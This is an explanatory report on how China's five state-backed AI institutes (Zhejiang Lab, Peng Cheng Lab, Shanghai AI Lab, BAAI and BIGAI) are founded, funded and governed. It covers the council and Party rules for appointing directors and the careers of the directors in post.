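# How the directors of China's state-backed AI institutes are appointed and governed

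## What are the five institutes, and which governments back them?

AI research in China takes place in companies, universities and a smaller group of institutes that local governments have founded with public money, often with a university or a ministry. Five of these institutes matter both to AI development and to Chinese debate about its risks: Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Their work includes training large models, running computing centres and writing tests for other developers' models. A director heads each institute, though English-language pages often call the post dean or president. An institute's sponsors are the governments, universities and companies that found, fund or supervise it.

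All five institutes date from the years just after July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that generalisable intelligence became a research target with that plan, and that local governments later served as testbeds for the central government's aims. The institutes fit that account, since a provincial or city government helped found each one.

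### The levels of government

The sponsors come from four tiers of the Chinese state. The first is the central ministries, chiefly the Ministry of Science and Technology. The second is the provinces, such as Guangdong and Zhejiang, and four cities with the rank of a province, including Beijing and Shanghai. Other cities belong to a province and form the third tier, and districts within cities form the fourth. Shenzhen (in Guangdong) and Hangzhou (in Zhejiang) are sub-provincial cities, which rank below their provinces but above ordinary cities. The science ministry addressed its 2019 national guidance on research institutions, *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见*, to science departments from the provinces down to the sub-provincial cities.

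Chinese cities differ in rank. Shanghai's government is equal in rank to Guangdong's provincial government, while Shenzhen's is subordinate to it. A ministry has the same rank as a province and cannot simply give it orders, which is probably one reason the 2019 document took the form of "guiding opinions" that local governments may draw on in their own policies.

A Communist Party committee works alongside the government at every level, and its secretary outranks the governor or mayor. When Guangdong launched the laboratory that became Peng Cheng Lab, the provincial Party secretary and the governor attended the ceremony. Guangzhou Daily (2017) credited the Party committee and the government jointly with leading the project.

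### New-type research institutions

All five institutes are what China calls new-type research institutions (新型研发机构). The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) defines these nationally as independent legal entities that mainly do research, innovation and R&D services, have several kinds of investor, operate on market principles and hire flexibly. Their income can come from their funders, contracts, technical services and research grants. Older state laboratories had difficulty turning research into products, and the new model gives researchers a share in the profits from their inventions.

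An institution of this kind can register as a public institution (事业单位), a private non-profit or a company. Chinese universities and hospitals are usually public institutions. A government department creates and leads a public institution, but the institution's employees are not civil servants. A private non-profit should not pay dividends to its funders.

The first of these forms normally brings an administrative rank, a quota of state posts and limits on pay. But Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, reported a city policy that allows new-type institutions to be public institutions with no fixed rank, no quota of state posts and no ceiling on positions or total pay. Xia Ji, a think-tank researcher, described the result as a "four unlikes", which is something like a university, a research institute, a company and a public institution, but not quite any of them. The policy is attractive to a city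 that wants to hire scientists away from companies or foreign universities.

The ministry's guidance limits this freedom in a way that directly affects any director, because an institution's sponsors are responsible for it and its founders can dissolve it. The ministry also called for a Party organisation, and for a governing council at institutions with several investors.

Local governments tried the model before the ministry wrote rules for it. *Guangdong’s New R&D Institutes*, a University of California brief, describes Guangdong as a front runner whose experience informed national policy. Guangdong had 251 provincial-level new-type institutions by 2020, according to the provincial government's *广东省科技创新“十四五”规划*, its science plan for 2021–25. In its progress report for 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission counted 36 registered in the city. The label alone is therefore weak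 evidence of an institute's importance.

### The institutes one by one

| Institute | Start | Government sponsors | Universities and companies | Legal form | Size on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | 2017 | Zhejiang province | Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Public institution with mixed ownership | Over 1,500 people (2020) |
| Peng Cheng Lab | 2018 (launch in December 2017) | Guangdong, Shenzhen | Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and other partners | New-type institution; registration not established | About 410 scientists in strategic fields; total not established |
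| BAAI | 2018 | Beijing's science commission, Haidian District, science ministry | None established as founders | New-type institution; registration not established | Over 260 people, 94 of them part-time (2021) |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2020 | Shanghai | None established as founders | New-type institution; registration not established | Not established |
| BIGAI | 2020 | Beijing, science ministry | Peking and Tsinghua universities | Non-profit new-type institution; registration not established | About 30 senior scientists trained in the US and UK; total not established |

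**Zhejiang Lab** has the clearest founding record. The Zhejiang Provincial Government created it on 21 August 2017 through a public notice, *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), and it began operating on 6 September, according to China Daily's *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost AI development* (2018). The province, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba all provided money. The notice describes the university and Alibaba as the lab's "two cores", with other universities and firms as outlying points. It is the only one of the five institutes with a company documented as a founding funder. Yuan Jixin, then a deputy director, told a local newspaper that the lab was China's first public institution with mixed ownership, according to Wang, Wu and Ke's *底气十足的之江实验室首场校招不设人数上限* (2017). The lab's remit ranges from networks and information security to AI and smart manufacturing. By October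 2020 it had more than 1,500 people and was starting projects on computing power, energy efficiency and security, according to Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020).

**Peng Cheng Lab** may have been founded in either December 2017 or 2018. In December 2017 Guangdong launched its first four provincial laboratories, including a Shenzhen laboratory for cyberspace science and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a US export-control rule, includes nearly the same name among Peng Cheng's aliases. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by a German think tank on China, dates the lab to 2018 and names Guangdong and Shenzhen as the founders. The Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology was the main host institution. Guangzhou Daily listed eleven partners, including Huawei, Tencent, Tsinghua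 University and a state aerospace group, but did not say whether any of them funded the lab.

The lab's main contribution to AI is computing power. Its "Cloud Brain" system helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, and MERICS reports that it now helps run Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips.

Peng Cheng also has close military links. It hosts a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, and formally collaborates with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* surveys Chinese bodies that do work similar to the US and UK AI safety institutes. On 6 January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put the lab on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it any item covered by US export rules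 and should expect a refusal. The bureau cited support for China's military modernisation in a single statement of reasons covering Peng Cheng and six other Chinese organisations.

**BAAI** opened on 14 November 2018 with the science minister and the mayor of Beijing in attendance, according to *Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (Deng, 2018), a Peking University report. The report places BAAI under the "direction and support" of the city and its Haidian district. Beijing Daily names the municipal science commission and Haidian as co-founders. Neither account includes the science ministry among the founders, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists it as a funder alongside the city.

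BAAI is much smaller than Zhejiang Lab. Three years after its founding, it had just over 160 full-time research and engineering staff and 94 part-time scholars. It is best known for Wudao, an early Chinese large model with on the order of a trillion parameters, and for an annual conference that draws leading researchers from China and abroad.

Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled **Shanghai AI Lab** on 11 July 2020, the last day of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). At the same ceremony, companies and funds signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan for investment funds and industrial projects across the city, but this figure is not the lab's budget. MERICS's *Shanghai AI Lab* classes it as a new-type institution and counts state-backed labs of this kind among the frontrunners in advanced AI development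 in China. One of the lab's most widely used products is OpenCompass, a platform that ranks language models on existing tests.

**BIGAI** has the most specific goal of the five institutes. It was founded to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as a non-profit supported by the Beijing government and the science ministry, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as collaborators. Johnson also lists the Ministry of Education, which supervises both universities, as a supporter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the institute's approach as "small data, big task", which draws on neuroscience and how brains learn from few examples. The institute has chosen not to build ever larger language models. CSET also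 counts about 30 senior scientists there with degrees from leading American and British universities.

### What the sponsors provide

Reliable budget figures for the institutes are hard to find. Zhejiang's founding notice names the three parties that would pay for the lab but not the amount. The kinds of support are better documented. In its 2019 guidance, the Ministry of Science and Technology invited local governments to help new-type institutions with buildings, research equipment, staff housing and running costs.

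China Daily's *Science park centering on Zhejiang Lab inaugurated in Hangzhou*, for example, describes a planned park of about 90 hectares, with research buildings, a gymnasium and homes for staff. In 2017, two months after opening, the lab had more than 400 flats ready for recruits. It planned to hire 2,000 people by 2022 and hoped that over half would be people who had returned to China after studying abroad.

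Guangdong also treats computing power as public infrastructure. Its plan for 2021–25 lists Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain among the major scientific facilities to build, alongside the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. A lab that depends on equipment of that size has few alternatives if its sponsors lose interest.

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's 2025 report describes steady funding for three to five years, with a list of forbidden uses instead of detailed spending rules. The passage is about the city's reforms to research management and does not mention Shanghai AI Lab, so it is unclear whether the lab is funded this way.

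It is less clear what a ministry's backing adds to a city's. The 2019 guidance opens national research programmes to any qualifying new-type institution, whoever its sponsors are, so ministry backing is not needed for access. The ministry does give BAAI central money, if *Chinese AISI Counterparts* is right. Peking University's description of BIGAI mentions the ministry's support but gives no terms. A ministry probably also brings standing, because a minister's presence at the opening signals to other agencies and universities that the project is of more than local interest. This is an inference from the launches, and no document states it.

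### National laboratory status

The national laboratories are a small top tier that the central government designates, and the full list is not public. Membership affects an institute's resources. Guangdong undertook to raise provincial and city matching funds for its national laboratories and to help them with construction and recruitment. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reports similar support, including permanent buildings and wide freedom for the laboratories to manage their own money. Membership could also affect control, because the central government may well have a say in who runs an institute it has designated. In that case, the founding documents of a province or city would only partly describe how the institute is governed.

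Provinces have openly competed for national laboratory status. Zhejiang's notice lists winning a national laboratory in network information among the lab's aims. Guangdong's governor presented the provincial laboratories of 2017, including Peng Cheng's forerunner, as a "reserve team" for the national tier. Song, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *我国省实验室的建设体系分析与相关建议研究*, count more than 100 provincial laboratories across the country.

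It is much harder to establish which institutes have won national laboratory status. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy could find only unofficial sources that call Peng Cheng Lab and Shanghai AI Lab national laboratories. Official documents narrow the possibilities a little but don't name the laboratories. Guangdong's plan records two in the province by 2020, its first. Shanghai's 2025 report counts three in the city and adds that the national laboratories have led the creation of alliances in brain-computer interfaces, new drugs and AI for science. An AI for science alliance would suit Shanghai AI Lab, though other laboratories in the city could also lead one. MERICS begins its profile of Peng Cheng with the national laboratory system but describes the lab itself as a new-type institution under Guangdong and Shenzhen.

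On this evidence, Peng Cheng probably has national status, because unofficial reports support it and the lab has one of only two places in its province. Shanghai AI Lab may also have national status. The record shows an ambition for Zhejiang Lab to gain that status, but does not show that it did.

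## Who has the power to appoint and direct the institutes' heads?

Of the five institutes, Zhejiang Lab has the clearest formal rule about its head, though the rule is only one clause long. In the 2017 notice that created the lab, the Zhejiang Provincial Government prescribed a "director responsibility system under the leadership of the council" (理事会领导下的主任负责制). This means that the director runs the lab and is accountable for it, under the leadership of a governing board that represents the sponsors.

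The notice does not specify who sits on the council, who chairs it or whether it chooses the director. The province told the lab to improve its internal management quickly, so it presumably left these matters to a charter, but the charter is not readily available. The remaining details have to come from national rules. The science ministry and the Communist Party wrote separate rules, which differ on who picks a director.

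### Council or Party committee

Most state research institutes in China have no working council. *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* (Xu, Ding and Liu, 2025) reports that state-owned institutes are mainly run by a director under a Party committee, while institutes outside state ownership are mainly run by a council. Xu writes as an insider, as a member of the science and education committee of Beijing's political advisory body.

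The two models differ in who takes the major decisions. A Party committee is the Party's organisation inside an institute, and a Party secretary heads it. The Party has explained the committee's relationship with the institution's head most fully in its guidance for universities, where presidents work under Party committee leadership. That guidance does not bind research institutes and is only an analogy. It describes the committee as the "leadership core", which decides major questions and checks that the president carries them out, but should also support the president in using the post's legal powers. Under the other model, the council takes the major decisions and the director answers to it.

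Power has shifted back and forth between Party committees and directors. According to Xu and colleagues, before China's economic reforms Party committees led research institutes and the government allocated their staff, money and equipment. Directors later gained more authority. Institutes became more dynamic, but many pursued short-term goals and lost staff. In 2017 three central agencies issued guidance on charters for institutes under the central government, which encouraged councils where conditions allowed and confirmed the Party organisation's place in governance. State institutes then widely adopted Party committee leadership, and most still have no council. Zhejiang chose the less common council model for a lab it largely funds.

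### The science ministry's rules

In its 2019 guidance, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology asks new-type research institutions with several investors to have a charter as well as a council. The charter should set out the council's duties and membership, how its chair and members get their posts, and where the institution's money comes from.

The ministry wants funders, experts from the field and representatives of the institution on the council. It gives the council the power to:

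- select the head of the institution
- write and amend the charter
- review development plans, annual plans, budgets and pay.

The head is usually the institution's legal representative, with full responsibility for research and daily management, and must carry out the council's resolutions. An advisory committee advises on strategy, major scientific questions and research ethics. The Party organisation's task is "political guidance", and the ministry does not give it a vote on the director.

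The ministry sets no term of office for a head and no procedure for removing one. A council that selects the head could presumably also replace them, but that would depend on the institute's charter. An institute can keep its charter private without breaking the ministry's guidance, which only encourages institutions to publish important matters and annual reports. The guidance requires the council model only "in principle", so local governments may use a different one.

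Some councils do have these powers. Xu and colleagues describe two Beijing institutes, one for quantum science and one for brain science, where the board chooses the head and decides the research direction, the annual budget and the commercial use of results. The scientists decide whom to hire, which projects to pursue and what equipment to buy.

Elsewhere the council can have little real control. Xu and colleagues report that some council members do not represent the funders, which leaves insiders with too much control. Some institutes fill their councils with academicians (elected members of China's two national academies) and university presidents who are too busy to govern. Others have a chair so senior that nobody can enforce a fixed term or assess the chair's work. The paper has no figures on how common these problems are. If the paper is right, a director under such a council could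 have more freedom than the formal rules allow, at least until a sponsor steps in.

### The Party's rules

The Party has its own procedure for choosing the leaders of public institutions. The General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued the current rules in January 2022, according to Xinhua's *CPC releases rules on managing public institution leadership* (2022). The full text, *事业单位领导人员管理规定*, covers institutions that belong to a Party committee, a government or a government department at provincial level or above. For institutions under lower-ranking cities, each province's Party committee writes its own version.

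Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) very probably comes under these rules, since it described itself in a 2020 recruitment notice as a public institution directly under the provincial government. It also advertised 10 billion yuan in special funding from the province, which gives the provincial government strong influence over the lab whatever the council's powers are.

An appointment under the Party's rules has five steps:

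1. A Party committee and its organisation department, which handles personnel, propose to start a selection. The rank of the post determines which committee is in charge.
2. They look for candidates inside the institution or send someone from outside. They can also hold an open competition or ask an agency to search. They then consult a chosen group of people through interviews and meetings.
3. They vet each candidate's politics, character, ability, working style and honesty. Political and moral qualities count for more than management skill or results, and votes or scores alone should not settle the matter.
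4. The Party committee reaches a collective decision. It either makes the appointment itself or decides whom to recommend or nominate.
5. The new leader takes office by election, direct appointment or contract. For promotions to many posts, the organisers must announce the name at least five working days in advance, and the new leader usually serves a year's probation.

A scientist can move directly from a technical post to the top job if a higher organisation department agrees. The Party can also relax the usual qualifications for exceptional people and for major national projects, again with higher approval. These exceptions are important for AI institutes because a leading researcher may have little experience of administration.

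Terms last three to five years, and a leader should usually spend no more than ten years in the same post. The leadership team sets goals for each term and normally sends them to the supervising authority for approval or filing. The Party monitors leaders' loyalty, their use of state assets and their pay, and it regulates their outside jobs and private travel abroad.

The grounds for removal are broad. A leader should normally be removed after failing an annual or end-of-term assessment, receiving a marginal rating two years in a row, or being too ill to work for more than a year. Misconduct and the end of a contract are also grounds, as are "work needs or other reasons", so a Party committee can replace a director without finding fault. The Party's separate 2022 rules on moving unsuitable officials out of their posts, *推进领导干部能上能下规定*, list weak political ability as the first reason. Those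 rules are mainly for officials in Party and state bodies, but public institutions must use them as a reference.

### How the two sets of rules fit together

The ministry gives the choice of director to the council, while the Party gives it to a Party committee. A lab can satisfy both if the committee settles on a name and the council then formally selects that person. The Party's rules allow this, because a committee can nominate a candidate without making the appointment itself. A lab like Zhejiang's probably works this way, but no public document describes its procedure.

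The provincial government announced that Wang Jian would be the lab's director, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*. Outsiders can see only this last step of the appointment. The announcement does not show who made the decision, but it suggests that the province treats the post as one of its own.

The Zhejiang Provincial Government appoints and removes the heads of some institutes other than Zhejiang Lab. In a March 2023 notice, it named new heads for its development planning institute and its geological institute and removed their predecessors, without giving reasons or mentioning a council. It also moved officials in and out of the finance, energy and agriculture departments in the same notice. The notice does not mention Zhejiang Lab's director, so it shows the province's usual practice, not a rule for the lab.

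### A documented case: Shenzhen Bay Laboratory

Shenzhen Bay Laboratory, a biomedical laboratory, has published a much fuller account. Guangdong's Party committee and government started it, like Peng Cheng Lab's forerunner, as a provincial laboratory in the "reserve team" for national laboratories. The structural biologist Yan Ning (Nieng Yan in English) became its director in March 2023.

According to Shenzhen Bay Laboratory (2023), the talent work team of Shenzhen's municipal committee recommended Yan, and the province's leadership team for high technology agreed. The laboratory's own "development coordination team" then reviewed and approved the appointment. On 22 March, city and provincial officials read out the decision at a staff meeting chaired by the laboratory's Party secretary, Hu Xiaojun.

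The city's proposal needed the province's agreement, which fits their ranks. The account does not mention a council. The development coordination team may do a council's job, but the laboratory does not name the team's members. It also does not state the length of term or who could remove Yan.

Yan was already the founding president of the Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation (SMART) when she became director of Shenzhen Bay Laboratory. SMART's *Prof. Nieng Yan was Appointed as the Director of Shenzhen Bay Laboratory* (2023) describes the laboratory post as concurrent, so she led both institutions at once. A different person served as the laboratory's Party secretary. The executive vice director, Wu Yundong, had been at the laboratory during its first four years and could presumably handle much of the daily work.

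This is evidence of how a similar laboratory appoints its head, but Peng Cheng's process may have been different. Although both laboratories are in the same province and city, Peng Cheng works on computing and cyber security, has military partners and may be a national laboratory. Any of these could bring more agencies into the process.

### What a Party secretary controls

Dual leadership is the division of authority between a director and a Party secretary, whether two people hold the posts or one. The secretary usually handles personnel, discipline and political study, and the director handles research and daily management. In practice, the two jobs overlap most on personnel.

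Under the Party's 2022 rules, who chooses the department heads inside a public institution depends on how the institution is led. Where it is under Party committee leadership, the committee chooses them. Where the administrative head is in charge, the head and the Party's leader must first discuss the candidates fully. The Party organisation then either decides or proposes names to a joint meeting of Party and administrative leaders. A director can therefore be in charge of an institute and still need the Party organisation's agreement to appoint a department head.

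Directors probably have the most freedom in hiring ordinary researchers. The science ministry tells new-type institutions to recruit openly and pay market salaries, and wants them to choose their own research topics and form their own teams.

Directors who belong to the Party share responsibility for Party work, so having a separate director and Party leader does not separate science from politics. If one person holds both posts, the required discussion between the two leaders serves little purpose, and the main check on the director comes from the authorities above the institute.

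### The five institutes

**Zhejiang Lab** certainly uses the council model, and the Party likely controls the choice of director. The names of its council chair and Party secretary are not readily available in public sources, so it is unclear whether one person holds two of the posts.

The same names are also hard to find for **Peng Cheng Lab**, and its charter has not been located. If it is a public institution under Shenzhen, Guangdong's version of the Party rules would probably apply. If it is a national laboratory, the central government may make the final decision.

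**BAAI** is the clearest exception to the Party's rules on public institutions. According to Xu and colleagues, it is registered as a private non-profit. Civil servants, including the Beijing officials who fund BAAI, cannot sit on the council of such a body. BAAI instead has a strategic guidance committee, which considers strategy, major allocations of resources, the commercial use of results and evaluation, as well as an academic committee and an evaluation committee.

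Xu and colleagues say that this arrangement gives scientists freedom within limits. They do not say whether the strategic guidance committee chooses BAAI's director, and they do not name BAAI's council chair or Party secretary. The Party can still exert influence, because the ministry's guidance calls for a Party organisation at private non-profits too. CSET's translation adds that large non-profits of this kind almost certainly have Party members who answer to Party superiors.

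**Shanghai AI Lab** may have its own arrangement. City officials admitted that they had solved some problems at new-type institutions case by case, without settled rules, according to Huanqiu's *探索负面清单式经费管理，上海推动新型研发机构高质量发展*. The offices of Shanghai's Party committee and government then jointly issued a policy to make the system more regular. Under the policy, city departments plan each institution that has strategic tasks and specify how to found and support it. Shanghai AI Lab would fit that description, but the article does not mention it. The lab's charter, council chair and Party secretary have not been confirmed.

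It is also unclear who has the power to appoint and direct Zhu Songchun, the director of **BIGAI**. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's operations as merged with those of AI centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities. Both are public universities, where the president works under a Party committee. Researchers with posts at BIGAI and one of the universities therefore probably answer to both institutions, and the university's Party committee may influence their careers even if it has no say in choosing BIGAI's director.

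## Where do the directors come from?

As of late 2026, people who built their careers in the technology industry run three of the five institutes: Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI. A senior professor runs Peng Cheng Lab, and a scientist who returned from California in 2020 runs BIGAI. Because little of the approval process is public, the directors' careers are some of the best evidence of what the sponsors wanted.

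### The directors in December 2026

Chinese press reports from September 2026 identified three of the directors: Gao Wen at Peng Cheng Lab (China News Service, 13 September), Zhou Bowen at Shanghai AI Lab (China Science Daily, 14 September), and Wang Jian at Zhejiang Lab (Zhejiang Daily, 26 September). A press release carried by Barchart (2026) identified Wang Zhongyuan as president of BAAI in June. The evidence for BIGAI is from October 2025, when *‘I have to do it’* (Thao and Ngo, 2025) called Zhu Songchun its founding director. No later change is on record at any of the five institutes.

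| Institute | Director | In post since | Who announced it | Earlier career | Posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | Wang Jian | July 2023 | Zhejiang provincial government | Microsoft Research Asia, Alibaba Cloud | None on record |
| Peng Cheng Lab | Gao Wen | The lab's founding | Not established | Professor of computer science | Dean and professor at Peking University (as of 2023) |
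| BAAI | Wang Zhongyuan | Early 2025 at the latest | Not established | Microsoft Research Asia, Facebook, Meituan, Kuaishou | None on record |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Zhou Bowen | April or July 2024 | Not established | IBM, JD.com, Frontis.ai | Tsinghua professorship, Frontis.ai |
| BIGAI | Zhu Songchun | 2020 | Not established | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Professorships at Peking and Tsinghua universities |

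In July 2026, *WAIC大咖说* (黄, 2026) called Zhou chief scientist of "Pujiang Lab" (浦江实验室), but two days later *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026) gave his usual titles of director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Lab. Zhou draws the same comparison with the steam engine in both articles, so he was probably speaking for the same organisation, or for two that share their leadership. Pujiang Lab could be the name of a national laboratory, which would fit the unofficial reports about Shanghai AI Lab's status, but neither article explains the name.

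### Recruits from industry

Shanghai AI Lab has twice had a company founder as its director. Tang Xiao'ou, who founded the facial-recognition company SenseTime, led the lab until his death in late 2023. He was also an academic, so he gave the lab both scientific standing and a link to a leading AI company. That link was also a drawback because of US measures against SenseTime. The Wire China's early 2025 who's who of Chinese AI lists three: export restrictions in 2019, a limit on American investment in 2021, and a designation as a Chinese military company in January 2025. The export restrictions came before the lab opened, so the lab's sponsor must have known about them.

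Zhou Bowen succeeded Tang on 1 April 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, or in July, according to MERICS. He may have started work some months before the public heard about it. Either way, the lab had no permanent director for at least three months, and it is unclear who ran it in the meantime.

Zhou has managed engineers on a scale that few university scientists have. He spent 14 years at IBM in the United States, where he became a director in its research division and was chief scientist of the Watson Group, IBM's AI business. From 2017 to 2021 he was a senior vice president of the online retailer JD.com and ran its cloud and AI business. He then founded a start-up, Frontis.ai.

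He describes running the lab more like a technology company than a traditional state institute. He told 范 and 江 that young researchers in each field choose an academic committee, which sets research directions, allocates resources and judges results. He compared the committees to product managers. He also said that researchers with an unconventional idea can get extra computing power and staff without writing a long application, and that one doctoral student ended up with a bigger team than some senior researchers. Nobody outside the lab has checked this account. If it is accurate, a director can change a good deal inside an institute even though the sponsors control the appointment.

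**Wang Jian** is the only one of the five directors whose appointment was clearly announced in public. The Zhejiang government named him on 18 July 2023, when the lab had 2,200 employees, according to Yicai Global. Wang, then 60, had held a senior post at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research arm in China, before he set up Alibaba Cloud in 2009 and managed the development of its operating system, Apsara. He replaced the lab's first director, Zhu Shiqiang. The province has not publicly given its reasons for the change.

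Local officials had already worked with Wang. About ten years ago, with Hangzhou's support, he developed City Brain, which used roadside cameras and cloud computing to count cars and adjust traffic lights, according to Zhejiang Daily. He has also run a large computing business and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. A province that wants its lab to build computing systems would find few people with both qualifications.

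**Wang Zhongyuan**, born in 1985, is much younger than the other directors. The Wire China lists his earlier employers as Microsoft Research Asia, Facebook and the delivery company Meituan, and other profiles add the short-video company Kuaishou. He has a doctorate from Renmin University in Beijing. He had become president by early 2025, but it is harder to establish exactly when he was appointed and which body chose him.

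Three of the institutes have changed directors, all between 2023 and early 2025, and each new director came from industry. Training large models was becoming an expensive engineering job in those years, so the sponsors may have decided they needed managers more than professors. None of the sponsors has given this reason, though, and three cases are too few to be sure.

### Senior professors

Gao Wen has led Peng Cheng Lab since it was founded and is the most senior academic of the five directors. According to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Gao Wen* (2023), he was also dean of a school at Peking University, led China's working group on audio and video coding standards, and chaired a national alliance of AI companies and researchers. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He has doctorates from the University of Tokyo and the Harbin Institute of Technology, whose Shenzhen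 campus hosted the new lab.

A director like Gao gives a sponsor scientific authority and access to the national leadership. In 2018 he led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the Politburo, according to The Wire China. That access was probably more useful than experience running a company to a city that wanted its provincial laboratory to become a national one.

A director who holds a second post has less time for the institute. Gao kept a deanship in Beijing while running Peng Cheng in Shenzhen, so his deputies presumably did much of the daily management. He was 68 in early 2025 and has been director for about eight years. If the Party's usual ten-year limit applies to Peng Cheng, its sponsors will need a new director by about 2028.

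At a Shanghai forum in September 2026, Gao also called for leading scientists and mission-oriented teams to have much more power over research, with fewer administrative procedures, China News Service reported. He was talking about Chinese research funding in general and did not criticise his own lab's sponsors.

**Huang Tiejun** headed Peking University's computer science department when he became BAAI's first director at its opening in November 2018, Deng reported. BAAI was new and had no researchers of its own, and a department head could bring in colleagues from the university. In an interview republished in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), he described BAAI as the "first stop" for AI researchers who want to work in Beijing. He wanted it to do work that universities can't do and companies are reluctant to do.

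Huang stayed at BAAI after Wang Zhongyuan took over as director, and by June 2026 he was chairman of its board of directors. BAAI therefore has a governing board as well as the strategic guidance committee that Xu and colleagues describe. A former director provides continuity as chairman, but also knows enough to second-guess his successor. It is unclear whether Huang was already chairman when BAAI chose Wang, and so whether he had a formal role in the choice.

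### Zhang Hongjiang at BAAI

Zhang Hongjiang was BAAI's chairman and never its director, though English-language coverage often presents him as its leader. His connections to both American research and Chinese business were unusually strong for someone in Chinese AI. He had helped set up Microsoft Research Asia and had been chief executive of Kingsoft, a Chinese software company. In 2022 the US National Academy of Engineering elected him a member.

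Zhang had stepped down as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) by early 2025, when The Wire China called him its former chairman. An undated Tsinghua University page also puts his chairmanship in the past. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a speaker's biography from a Singapore government conference on AI in December 2023, is headed "Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence", but its text calls him chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee. If the text is more accurate than the heading, he had left the chair by the end of 2023. It is unclear whether he still advises BAAI.

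At the time of that biography, Zhang was a partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital, an adviser to the private equity firm Carlyle and an independent director of three listed companies. Source Code had invested in ByteDance and Meituan. BAAI helps to start AI companies, so a chairman who is also an investor could learn about promising ones early. There is no evidence that Zhang used his position in this way.

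### An institute built around a returnee

BIGAI's sponsors built the institute for **Zhu Songchun** to run, and his theory of intelligence became its research programme.

Zhu was born in Hubei province in 1968, took his doctorate at Harvard and spent 18 years at UCLA, according to Thao and Ngo. (The Wire China gives 14 years. It also places him at BAAI, probably because the two Beijing institutes have similar names.) He became a leading researcher in computer vision. In 2004 he co-founded an institute in his hometown to build large datasets, but he had closed it by 2010, having concluded that data alone would not produce real intelligence. The deep-learning boom, which relied on large datasets, began soon afterwards.

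He moved to Beijing in August 2020. An earlier grant from Huawei had drawn suspicion in the United States and made it harder for him to get funding, and his daughter was going to skate for China at the 2022 Winter Olympics. Money was a large part of the attraction. "They are giving me resources that I could never get in the United States," he told a friend. Peking and Tsinghua universities gave him professorships, and the Beijing government agreed to fund the institute. People close to him told The Guardian that he received several hundred million dollars for research over the next five years. This figure is second-hand and may include money that did not go through BIGAI, but it is one of the few for what a sponsor has spent on any director's work.

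In return, Beijing got an established scientist with a distinctive plan and a network of former colleagues and students. CSET considers that network one reason to take the project seriously. Some of the scientists he recruited had trained under US government programmes.

This route ties the institute more closely to one person than the other routes do. If Wang Jian left Zhejiang Lab, another manager could run its projects, but if Zhu left BIGAI, the institute would have to decide whether to keep his approach. This route also attracts foreign scrutiny. Newsweek reported that US federal agencies had given at least $30 million to support Zhu's research, some of it for defence, and this drew political criticism in the United States. Some of his collaborators worried that his work would lose its independence in China. Zhu says he feels more focused and better supported in Beijing.

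### How the routes overlap

"Industry", "academia" and "returnee" are rough labels. Zhou Bowen worked for IBM in New York for longer than for any Chinese company, so he is as much a returnee as a recruit from industry. He also holds a chair at Tsinghua. Wang Zhongyuan and Wang Jian both worked for American companies, at least partly in China.

Four different local governments sponsor the institutes, but they choose directors from a fairly small circle, and the same few employers appear repeatedly. Gao, Huang and Zhu Songchun have all held posts at Peking University, while Wang Jian, Wang Zhongyuan and Zhang Hongjiang all worked at Microsoft Research Asia. The wider field is similar, with 16 of the 52 people in The Wire China's who's who having worked for Microsoft. Institute leaders also know one another. Huang and Wang Jian, for example, recorded a live podcast together at BAAI's conference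 in June 2026.

### Party membership and political seats

The two professors, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, have the clearest ties to the Communist Party. The Wire China's list identifies both as members, and Huang has belonged for almost three decades. The list does not identify Zhou Bowen, Wang Zhongyuan or Zhu Songchun as members, but this is weak evidence that they are not, since membership is often not public. Wang Jian is not on the list.

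Chinese media describe Zhou as a US citizen, according to The Wire China. If he is, he cannot belong to the Party, and somebody else must be the lab's Party secretary. It would also mean Shanghai put a foreign national in charge of one of China's leading AI laboratories, which would suggest that technical and management experience can outweigh political background.

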